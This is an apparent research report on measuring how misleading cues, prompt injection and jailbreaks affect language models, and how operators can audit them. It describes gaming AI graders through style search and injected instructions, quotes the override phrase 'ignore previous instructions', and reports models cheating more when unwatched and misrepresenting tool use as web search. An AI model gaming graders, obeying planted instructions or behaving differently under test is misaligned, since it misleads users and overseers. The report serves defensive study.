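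All five graders tended to give longer answers higher scores, but they differed in how they scored some other features. Changes that raised scores from one grader often failed with another, so a submitter usually needs access to the target grader or a similar one. Correcting the scores for simple features such as length barely reduced the gains.

#### Do later graders resist?

Newer graders seem much less sensitive to length in ordinary use. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on pairs of answers that people had also compared. The correlation between the difference in length and the grader's choice was below 0.011 for every grader. However, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that using stronger graders reduced the preference for length but did not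 eliminate it.

Norman and colleagues used only one set of grading instructions, which may explain part of the disagreement. Their result also doesn't rule out manipulation, since a submitter can test several changes and needs only one that works on a single answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a correlation of 0.0009 in their study, but the style search raised the scores it gave papers by more than two points.

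Some graders also favored the answer in a particular position. Qwen3 8B had the largest bias, choosing one position about 69% of the time when the order was balanced. Submitters can exploit this bias only if they control the order, and operators can largely cancel it by presenting each pair in both orders.

### Publishers and sellers

Publishers and sellers want a model to recommend their page or product over others. Khan and colleagues measured models' preferences for familiar source names, and these preferences give publishers and sellers a reason to imitate a respected name.

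*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) tested whether attaching signs of authority to research papers changes models' recommendations. It did in about 44% of cases, ranging from 31.0% for papers on machine translation to 57.8% for those on text summarization.

A mild instruction to disregard authority lowered the average rate only to 41.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Among the eight models, it helped four open-weight models but made the three frontier models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic more likely to change their recommendations. The instruction may have drawn attention to authority by mentioning it, but the result doesn't establish this.

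Only about 18% of the models' explanations mentioned an authority marker, so the explanations were a poor guide to the markers' effect on recommendations. Debiasing instructions reduced these mentions by 24.0 points but reduced the effect on recommendations by only 12.9 points. An operator who relied on the explanations would therefore overestimate how well the instructions worked.

These rates measure the advantage of having a marker that competitors lack. If the marker is easy to copy, that advantage will disappear once every competitor has the marker.

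#### Networks that mass-produce false stories

Some networks of websites publish many copies of the same false stories, apparently to influence chatbots' answers. Researchers disagree about how well this works. Some audits have found that chatbots often repeat the stories. Other researchers attribute the repetition to a shortage of good sources on some topics, which leaves a chatbot's search with little to find except the false story.

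The experiments on repeated text make the first explanation plausible. Hu and Qu found that repeating one statement could persuade a model more than having more speakers make it, which suggests that copies can count as evidence even when they aren't independent. But all their copies were in the prompt. A network must first get its pages into a model's training data or search results, where they may compete with accurate reports.

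The second explanation also has some indirect support. In Ravikiran and Vohra's English questions, models adopted a false attribution in 6.6% of cases when the question was easy for other models and 27.8% when it was hard for them. Models seem easier to mislead when they have less information, although a hard exam question isn't the same as a news topic with few sources.

The choice of questions could explain much of the disagreement between audits. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false story 40% of the time when there are no good sources and 2% of the time when there are some. In an audit where 80% of the questions lack good sources, it would repeat false stories in 32.4% of its answers. On a sample of ordinary news questions where 5% lack good sources, the same chatbot would do so in 3.9%.

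To separate the explanations, a researcher would have to vary the number of copies and the availability of good sources independently. If copies matter by themselves, adding more copies should increase repetition even when good sources are available. If the lack of good sources matters more, publishing one good report should reduce repetition sharply, however many copies exist.

The two explanations are compatible. A publisher who wants to influence chatbots has good reason to pick topics that nobody else has covered, because a false story faces the least competition there. The lack of coverage leaves models with poor cues, and a publisher who deliberately exploits it is also manipulating them. Publishing accurate reports would help in either case.

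### Writers of hidden instructions

In an indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in a web page, email or file so that a model reading it will follow them. The model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved content as one sequence of text. Developers train models to give some parts of this sequence priority over others, but that priority is learned behavior and can fail.

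Unlike a hidden instruction, a forged crest can work on a model that keeps data and instructions perfectly separate. Kumar and Chopra make the same point about agents, which could ignore a document's request to override their instructions and still accept its false account of the task. A low success rate for hidden instructions is therefore not evidence that a model resists false authority cues.

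Many attempts combine the two weaknesses. For example, an attacker might label a hidden instruction as coming from the operator so that the model treats it as one it should obey. The label is a cue of authority, and it helps the attacker only because the model can't reliably identify where the text came from.

A submitted answer can contain instructions addressed to its grader. Yang, Hooi and colleagues compared four standard kinds of these injections with their style search. The injections raised average scores by 0.65 to 1.29 points, depending on the kind and the grader, while the style search raised them by 1.35 to 2.01. The team suggests that graders have learned to recognize injected instructions but remain vulnerable to changes in style. This may be right, but the comparison was unfair because each injection had only one attempt and the style search had 25.

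Some manipulations are harder to classify. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that a program giving the same irrelevant reply to every question could achieve an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic ranking of chatbots. This is hard to explain by a preference for good style, since the reply answered none of the questions. Yang, Hooi and colleagues group this method with prompt injection. In their tests on later graders, it raised average scores by only 0.42 to 1.09 points.

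An injection's success rate must also be interpreted in light of the attacker's goal. Raising a grader's score by a point requires only a slightly different judgment, while making an agent send private files to a stranger requires an action the agent has good reasons to refuse. The second attack could do more harm even if it succeeds much less often.

### How the number of attempts changes the rate

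If each attempt has the same probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the probability of at least one success is about 63%.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
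|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% |

An attack success rate reported without the number of attempts can describe either a fairly safe model or a very vulnerable one. Which number matters also depends on what the attacker wants. Someone trying to break into one company needs at least one success there, while someone who plants a page for any agent to read may care only about the total number of successes. At a 1% success rate, a million readings would give about 10,000.

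#### Why real attempts are not independent

Repeating an identical attempt may not improve an attacker's odds. If a model always gives the same response to the same input, an attempt that fails once will fail every time, so a 1% chance of success remains 1% over 100 attempts unless the attacker changes something.

Targets also differ in how vulnerable they are. If an attack has a 5% chance of success per attempt in one fifth of cases and no chance in the rest, its average success rate on the first attempt is 1%. After 100 attempts, it has succeeded in only about 20% of cases, because more attempts don't help where the chance is zero. Applying the formula to the 1% average would have given 63%.

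Attackers who learn from failures can do better than the formula predicts. In the style search, each score helped guide the next attempt. An operator who notices the failures can lower the success rate by blocking the sender.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of repetition alone by sending 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an open-weight model from 2023. With one response per request, an AI evaluator found no successes. With 100 responses per request and some randomness in the model's choice of words, the evaluator found at least one success for 50% of the requests. An informal manual check found about 42%.

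A 50% success rate after 100 attempts could mean that each attempt has about a 0.7% chance of succeeding on every request, or that it has a 5% chance on half of the requests and no chance on the others. After 1,000 attempts, the success rate would be almost 100% in the first case and still 50% in the second. A developer can distinguish these cases by reporting the success rate at several numbers of attempts.

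Errors in judging success also accumulate over repeated attempts. If an evaluator wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, it will report at least one success in about 63% of cases where all 100 attempts failed. In the same experiment, a cruder test that checked only whether refusal phrases were absent reported success for all 50 requests, partly because it accepted incoherent text.

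Unequal numbers of attempts can also reverse a comparison between attacks. On another model, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues first found a success rate of 32% for an attack with one response per request and 64% for one with up to 25. When they allowed both attacks up to five responses, the rates were 66% and 16%. They also reduced the second attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

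## How can one measure whether the cues still hold in a deployment?

An attack success rate measures how a model responds to a misleading cue, but not how often cues mislead in a particular deployment. An operator has to examine the inputs the deployment receives to find that out.

### Auditing a cue

The most direct method is to check a random sample:

1. List the cues the model is known to follow, using paired questions, inserted hints or an automated search like UNMASK.
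2. Draw a random sample of recent inputs.
3. For each input, record which answer each cue suggests, if any.
4. Work out the right answer from the facts of the case, without looking at the model's answer or relying on the cue.
5. For each cue, calculate its frequency (how often it suggests an answer), its validity and the share of conflict items.

Suppose a cue was right in 95% of the test cases where it suggested an answer. The operator samples 1,000 live inputs. The cue suggests an answer in 400 of them and is right in 340, so its validity is 85%. The usual margin of error for a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases is:

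1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error is about 3.5 points, so the cue's true validity is probably between 81.5% and 88.5%, and chance is unlikely to explain the drop from 95%. The cue's frequency is 40%, plus or minus 3 points. Conflict items make up 60 of the 1,000 inputs, or 6%, plus or minus 1.5 points.

Sixty conflict items are too few to measure precisely how well the model handles them. If the model got 30 right, its accuracy would be 50%, with a margin of error of almost 13 points. The operator can narrow that margin by labeling more inputs that contain the cue, but has to leave these extra inputs out when estimating the cue's frequency.

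Labeling by hand is slow, so operators often have another model decide which answers are right. If a grader accepts a share *t* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, the operator can correct for its errors:

validity = (share the grader accepts − f) / (t − f)

If a grader accepts 90% of correct answers (*t* = 0.9) and 20% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.2), and it accepts 76% of the cue's answers, the cue's estimated validity is (0.76 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.8. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that this kind of correction stays unbiased when the live accuracy differs from the accuracy in the data used to measure *t* and *f*, as long as *t* and *f* stay the same, while several other corrections become biased. But a grader that follows the same cue as the model will accept most of the cue's wrong answers. With *t* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.85, the divisor *t* − *f*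 is only 0.1, so an error of 2 points in the measured share of accepted answers becomes an error of 20 points in the validity.

### Studying traffic that nobody reads

Privacy rules often prevent an operator from reading conversations, but AI companies now publish studies of conversations that no researcher has read. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in which three outside groups studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote questions, such as what type of guidance the person wanted, and Claude answered them for every conversation. The researchers saw only the resulting categories and their percentages.

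The results were sensitive to the wording of the question, and errors were hard to catch because nobody could compare a category with the conversations in it. The groups therefore tested their questions on WildChat, an open dataset of chatbot conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude traffic, and because of this distribution shift, some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude traffic.

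Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google’s AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, used a different pipeline for 14.65 million interactions with Google's AI products. Filters removed personal details, Gemini models summarized each interaction, and a program grouped the summaries and dropped every group with fewer than ten users. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* describes a stricter method that mathematically limits how much any one conversation can affect the published summary.

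These methods are better suited to studying topics than cues. A summary such as "asks about a bill" may lose the exact word, layout or source name that the model responds to. An operator could avoid this by having a program count each cue in the raw text and report only the totals. Dropping small groups can also remove conflict items, which are often rare.

#### Whom the samples leave out

Outsiders can't check the companies' figures. "There is no independent source to corroborate it", the researcher Anka Reuel told the journalist Eileen Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which pools 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets whose users gave consent. WildChat's conversations came from people who agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models.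 *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that these people are probably more technical than the average user.

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used software to classify 8.7 million messages from 973 organizations that subscribe to ChatGPT Enterprise.

| Sample | Period | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot | April–May 2026 | Use outside Claude.ai and Claude Code |
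| Iscenko and colleagues | Two weeks in April 2026 | Content of paid API requests, Google Workspace and several other products |
| Chatterji and colleagues | October 2025 to March 2026 | Personal accounts, the API and other subscription plans |
| WildChat, first release | April 2023 to May 2024 | Everyone who didn't agree to publication |
| AI Observatory | 2023–2025 | Users outside the seven datasets |

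Researchers often filter conversation logs before analyzing them. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) began with about 1.04 million WildChat conversations, kept the 478,498 in English, and then excluded those tagged as adversarial or explicit. Excluding the tagged conversations is sensible for a study of ordinary failures, but it removes many of the inputs most likely to contain misleading cues. In the classroom chatbot logs of *EduWild* (2026), only 900 of 1,726 conversations came from the intended users. Most of the others came from teachers trying out chatbots they had built, so an audit of the whole log would partly have measured the teachers' test questions.

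Inputs can differ considerably even between one company's products. In a study Anthropic released in November, covering 207,049 sessions, data analysis accounted for 33.7% of sessions in Claude and 48.1% in Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). A published study can help an operator decide what to look for, but the operator still needs to sample inputs from their own deployment.

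### Have the inputs moved?

A quicker check needs no labels. The operator mixes equal numbers of old and new inputs, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and tests it on inputs it hasn't seen. If it is right only half the time, it has found no difference. An accuracy of *a* can be read as a distance:

distance = 2a − 1

The distance ranges from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets that don't overlap. A weak classifier can fail to detect differences, so the true distance is at least as large as the measured one, apart from sampling error.

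In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) applied the method to seven public conversation datasets. They hid the chatbots' replies and deleted markers that would have given a dataset away, such as placeholders for names. A classifier still identified the right dataset 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. It told two releases of WildChat apart with 62.8% accuracy, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.26. For two collections of conversations that users had chosen to share, the accuracy was 86.8% and the distance about 0.74.

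The operator can compare two sets of requests by their average features, such as the share of requests on each topic. The distance between the sets is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares. Two random halves of one dataset also differ slightly, so Suh and Chang used that difference as a noise floor. When they compared users' purposes in two of the datasets, the distance was 13.05 points and the noise floor was 1.27.

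Comparing averages is easier to interpret but misses a lot. When Suh and Chang selected conversations to match pairs of datasets on topics, purposes, follow-ups and length, the classifiers' accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 points, to between 75% and 83%.

#### Large harmless shifts and small ruinous ones

These distances give some indication of performance. Suh and Chang also trained models to imitate the users in each dataset and tested them on the other datasets. The easier two datasets were to tell apart, the more the models' predictions deteriorated, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 for two families of models. But we can't tell from a correlation across datasets whether a particular shift affects a particular cue.

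For example, three changes could have very different effects on the earlier support-desk model, which is right 94% of the time in an ordinary month.

| Change | Best possible accuracy in telling old requests from new | The model's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A new web form adds the same line to every request | 100% | 94% |
| The invoice page breaks | At most 60% | 74% |
| The technical team takes over failed payments | 50% | 74% |

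The new line makes old and new requests very easy to distinguish, but it does no harm if the model ignores it. When the invoice page breaks, only 200 in 1,000 requests change, so the distance is at most 0.2. The model still loses 20 points because all of those requests are conflict items. In the last row, the 200 in 1,000 requests about failed payments used to go to billing. Customers write the same requests as before, so no test of the inputs can detect the change. The operator would have to notice that the right answers had changed.

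A test for distribution shift is more useful if the operator also runs it on the known cues. For example, a sudden rise in requests that mention invoices is a reason to label some of them, even if the inputs as a whole have barely changed.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods try to estimate accuracy from unlabeled inputs. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses the model's confidence. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the old, labeled inputs. The method finds the confidence level that 90% of those inputs exceed, say 0.7. If only 82% of the new inputs exceed 0.7, it estimates the new accuracy at 82%. On image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

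This method can fail when the cue itself makes the model confident. If the support-desk model is confident whenever the word "invoice" appears, it will be just as confident in the month when the page breaks, and the estimate will hardly fall.

#### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that without assumptions about the shift or the model, no method can estimate accuracy correctly in every case, because the same new inputs are compatible with different right answers and therefore with different accuracies. Their example uses two bell curves, but the same problem can be shown with simple counts at a second support desk.

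In the past, 500 of 1,000 requests were about billing. Of these, 300 contained the word "invoice" and 200 didn't. None of the 500 technical requests contained it. A model that sent requests with the word to billing and all others to the technical team was right 800 times. Now 540 of 1,000 requests contain the word, and there are two possible explanations:

- **More customers have billing problems, and they write as before.** Since 60% of billing requests contain the word, there must be 900 of them. The model sends the other 360 to the wrong team and is right 64% of the time.
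- **Each kind of message still means what it did.** Two in seven requests without the word are about billing, as before. That is about 131 of the remaining 460, so the model is right about 87% of the time.

Counting how often the word appears can't distinguish 64% from 87%, but labeling 100 random requests almost certainly would. Importance weighting, a common method that gives more weight to old labeled cases that resemble the new inputs, would yield 87%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods usually assume that the relation between inputs and answers hasn't changed. That relation often has changed when a cue stops being valid, so these methods can fail in the cases an audit is meant to find.

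In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) consider how strongly unobserved factors might influence the result and calculate a bound on worst-case performance for each strength. This shows the uncertainty better than a single estimate would, but someone still has to judge which strengths are plausible.

#### Recent tests on language models

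Another label-free signal is agreement, either among repeated answers from one model or between models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from the GPT-4.1 family on hard science and mathematics questions, sampling each question 50 times. Agreement correlated positively but weakly with correctness, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

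GPT-4.1, the largest model, gave the most consistent answers, but its consistent answers were among the least reliable. On 77% of the science results, at least 40 of its 50 answers were the same, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. For GPT-4.1 mini with written reasoning, the majority answer was wrong in 28% of such cases. These models date from 2025 and the questions were hard for them, so current models probably make fewer such errors. Ding also found that GPT and two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. Models that rely on the same misleading cue would produce this pattern, so agreement between different companies' models isn't independent confirmation.

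Other results from 2026 are mixed:

- *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement to adjust a model's stated confidence. When the language of the questions changed, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's own token probabilities. The method's mathematical guarantee doesn't cover such shifts.
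- *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tried a range of label-free confidence measures on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. On long answers, all of them were close to chance.
- *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) trained a detector to judge from a video model's internal activity whether it had seen enough to answer. On new data, the detector was right 14% of the time with its old threshold and 87% with one chosen from new labeled examples.

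The video result suggests that any threshold, including the one Garg and colleagues use, may fail when carried over to a new setting. The detector's scores were still informative, but the threshold between "yes" and "no" had moved. One label-free correction couldn't find the new threshold because it relied on predictions made with the old one.

### When a model suspects a test

Operators also rely on tests they write themselves, since these can include many more conflict items than ordinary traffic does. But models increasingly generate text about possibly being tested, and may then behave differently. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 did this more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behavior harder to predict.

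Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity. In 43% of its automated audit transcripts, a judge concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that these figures don't show how much the behavior changed or in which direction.

In an informal experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two models a task that invited cheating, with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The line lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from one environment.

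In an audit of cues, the test's appearance can itself act as a cue. Planted conflict items tend to look artificial, and a model that recognizes them might reason more carefully than it would about a real customer's request. The test would then overstate the model's accuracy on real conflict items.

#### Comparing suspicion in tests and in use

A developer can check for this problem by measuring how often a model classifies a conversation as a test, both in testing and in deployment. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. The copies classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. They relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style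 questions or a request for a file named "solution.py".

A model that can identify a test when asked may not suspect one during a task. GPT-5.2 expressed this suspicion in 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts from alignment tests, which check for behavior its developers don't want, and in only 0.018% of real conversations.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a new model, Beam. Beam voiced suspicion about as often in safety tests as on deployment prompts, except in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out unspoken suspicion.

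### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues avoid most signs of a test by using real conversations. They take de-identified conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Graders then count how often the replies contain each kind of misbehavior. On three measures, GPT-5.2's suspicion that it was being tested in these replays was within a factor of 2.6 of its level in real use.

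The team used about 1.3 million conversations from four ChatGPT releases. They left out users who hadn't allowed their data to be used to improve models, temporary chats, employees, business and API customers, and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore apply best to the remaining users.

When the rate of a misbehavior changed by at least half between releases, the replays predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time in the categories where the team could compare methods. Predictions from a set of deliberately difficult prompts were right 54% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the replays were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. Their worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate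 was 35.2.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live system, such as how tools behaved. Using conversations from the previous release would alone have caused smaller errors, of at most about 2.5-fold. That is encouraging for operators who want to replay last month's inputs, though all four releases served the same product.

Outsiders can replay public conversations in place of a deployment's own. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 when they used WildChat and 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. Simulated users are another substitute, but their behavior depends heavily on their training data. When Suh and Chang had simulated users bring the same 100 mathematics problems to one model, its success rate ranged from 9.6% to 26.8%, depending on which dataset the users were trained on.

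Replays could also help audit cues, although Williams and colleagues didn't use them for this. An operator could replay each input twice, once as the user wrote it and once with the cue edited out, and compare the answers. This would produce paired questions with the wording and frequencies of real traffic.

Rare failures are hard to find with any of these samples. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

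## How can one measure how many inputs are hostile?

An audit shows how often a cue misleads a model, but not how often someone deliberately caused it to. Operators need to know what share of inputs are hostile so they can compare it with the break-even share, which was as low as 3 in 1,000 in one earlier example. Hostile inputs can come from the documents a model reads or from its users. Researchers have counted hostile documents more thoroughly than hostile users.

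### A count of hidden instructions on the web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate websites) for instructions addressed to language models. The pages came from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A program looked for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and found 27,860 matches. Two reviewers checked the matches, grouping many that were nearly identical, and confirmed 12,075. The rest included tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection attacks.

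| Who put the instruction there | Confirmed cases | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site operators | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributors, such as employers posting jobs | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, for example in comments | 220 | 127 | 81 |
| All | 12,075 | 9,676 | 285 |
| Rate per million searched | | 8.1 | 11.5 |

The page rate is the share of crawled pages that contain a hidden instruction, and the host rate is the share of websites with at least one such page. A single operator can change the page rate a lot while barely affecting the host rate, because one server setting can add the same line to every page of a site. If a site with 3,000 affected pages removed its line, the page rate would fall by almost a third and the host rate by less than half a percent. The host rate is therefore the better measure of how many operators hide instructions in their pages. For job boards and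 marketplaces, the page rate is more informative, since many independent contributors share one host.

Khodayari and colleagues found another 3,312 cases through Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected servers. These searches returned only matches, so they can't be used to calculate the rates, but they help describe the instructions. Just 54 templates account for 95% of the combined 15,387 cases. One template, which asks for a story, appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Another, which asks for the same text to be repeated indefinitely, appears on 1,019 pages and 1,018 hosts.

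#### Many of the instructions protect the site

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions by purpose, and an instruction could have more than one. They classed 8,894 as attempts to disrupt the model, mostly by making it produce garbage. They found 4,093 that try to protect personal or copyrighted material and 3,096 that try to expose automated visitors, for example by asking any AI to include a certain word in a form. Fewer try to improve the reputation of a product, person or source (1,521) or to steal data (13).

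Disruption and protection often overlap. Of 2,042 hosts, 1,864 have disruptive instructions and 1,795 have protective ones, so at least 1,617 have both. Many of these hosts' operators probably want models to produce garbage because it discourages scraping.

Other researchers define hostile inputs differently. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, grades web injections by the sender's intent. It rates harmless anti-scraping as low severity, manipulating hiring decisions as medium, scams and unauthorized payments as high, and destroying data as critical. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports another scan of Common Crawl that found pranks, attempts at self-promotion and helpful guidance for AI summaries. Google counted data theft and destruction as malicious, and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November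 2025. It published no absolute number, so the increase can't be converted into a rate.

A protective instruction can still be hostile to a particular model. If a user asks for a summary of a page and an instruction on the page makes the model output random numbers, the user gets a wrong answer whatever the page owner's motive. The model's operator should therefore count all injections when estimating errors, but only the malicious ones when estimating theft or fraud.

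#### Why the count is a lower bound

The phrase list can't find instructions in unfamiliar wording, in most other languages or in images. It also can't find instructions that a site shows to AI agents but not to ordinary crawlers. Manual checking removed most false matches but couldn't recover the instructions that the search missed. If the search caught half of all hidden instructions, the true rate would be about 16 per million pages.

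The count also leaves out deceptive pages that don't give the model instructions. For example, none of these scans would have found a page with a forged university crest and invented references. Such pages could be much more common than 8 per million.

#### Why a crawl differs from what an agent reads

An agent that read 50 random pages per task would encounter one of the counted instructions about once in 2,500 tasks. Real agents don't choose pages at random, and one that sticks to well-known sites should encounter fewer, because Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites and the highest rates on sites ranked between 100,000 and 1 million. Even among popular sites, though, job listings and shopping sites had elevated rates.

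Attackers can also draw agents to their pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, which the security company Zscaler discovered, whose operators first raised their pages' search rankings. A crawl counts each such page once, no matter how many agents read it.

The same applies to specialized collections of documents. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists at least 15 research manuscripts with hidden instructions, most of them to give a positive review. These manuscripts would be a negligible share of a billion web pages, but they matter a lot to a journal whose reviewers use AI.

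Not every instruction on a page reaches the model. At least 45% of the cases in the crawl were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page and that many tools discard. The most relevant count would therefore come from an agent's own logs of the text the model received.

#### How often models complied

To find out whether the instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarize the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, for 5,200 trials in all.

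| Format | Followed the instruction | Failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The small models complied most often, in 8.0% of the plain-text trials. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that plain text makes a hidden instruction look like ordinary content, while the other three formats preserve signs that it was hidden, such as markup and styling. The snapshot is the best evidence for this, because the low compliance with HTML and raw responses came partly from models that never finished the task. Many pages in those two formats were too long for some models.

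These rates probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve, since most of the instructions are old, generic and not written for these models. They also cover only summaries, and the rates might be higher or lower for an agent with access to email or payments.

### Counts of hostile users

Companies see their users' inputs but seldom publish the share that is hostile. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* reported 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. The January 2026 edition reported 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, and the 2025 edition reported 690,000 for the first half of 2025.

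This 17-fold rise in a year doesn't show how much more hostile users became, because Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts it has in total or how its detection changed. The stated grounds for a ban have also widened from violations of the usage policy to include violations of the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. The count can therefore include people who asked honest questions from an unsupported country.

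Appeals are weak evidence of how many bans were mistaken. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned about 11% of appealed bans (42,000 of 398,000), but only 3.5% of banned users appealed, and they may differ from the rest.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts networks rather than accounts, and reports over 40 disrupted since February 2024. One network could be a handful of people or a large operation, so the count doesn't give the rate of hostile inputs.

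*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system, which screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. If attacks were equally common in both periods and the newer system caught at least as many, then at least 87% of the earlier flags were false alarms. The share of inputs flagged can therefore be a poor estimate of the share that are attacks.

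#### Public conversations

In public datasets, the measured share of hostile inputs depends mostly on how researchers define an attack. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) covers 2.2 million conversations. It counts a conversation as an attempted jailbreak (talking a model out of its safeguards) if a program rates the user's messages as toxic. This definition includes an angry insult but misses a polite jailbreak attempt disguised as fiction. When the researchers read a sample of conversations from three of their sources, most were not jailbreak attempts.

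The people in public datasets are also unusual. According to *JailbreakHunter* (2024), jailbreak attempts are typically more common on anonymous public platforms than on commercial ones. In other datasets, researchers choose the share of hostile inputs. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues combined 3,900 jailbreaks with 19,650 harmless requests to test detectors. The resulting 17% share doesn't measure how common jailbreaks are in real traffic.

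| Source | What counts as a case | Result | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | A page with an explicit instruction to a model, malicious or not | 9,676 pages | 1.2 billion addresses |
| Google | A malicious instruction on a web page | 32% increase in three months | Not published |
| Anthropic | An account banned for breaking any of several rules | 11.4 million in six months | Not published |
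| OpenAI | A disrupted network of policy violators | Over 40 in about 20 months | Not published |
| Cunningham and colleagues | An exchange that a weapons classifier flags | 0.05% | Production traffic |

None of these counts measures how many users fake a cue to change a model's answer. Someone who falsely claims to be a doctor to get a better answer may not break any rules, and a banned spammer may not have tried to deceive the model.

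### Correcting a count for detector errors

An operator who wants to know what share of a particular deployment's inputs are hostile usually has to rely on a detector, which misses some attacks and flags some harmless inputs. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) defines the missed-attack rate as the share of malicious inputs that the detector lets through, and the benign pass rate as the share of harmless inputs that it lets through.

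Let *t* be the share of attacks the detector catches (1 minus the missed-attack rate) and *f* the share of harmless inputs it flags (1 minus the benign pass rate). If *s* is the true share of attacks, the detector flags a share *ts* + *f*(1 − *s*) of all inputs. Solving for *s* gives:

s = (share flagged − f) / (t − f)

This is the same correction as for a grader's errors in an audit. Suppose a detector catches 80% of attacks, clears 99% of harmless inputs and flags 1.5% of traffic. The true share of attacks is then (0.015 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 0.63%. For 100,000 inputs, the numbers are:

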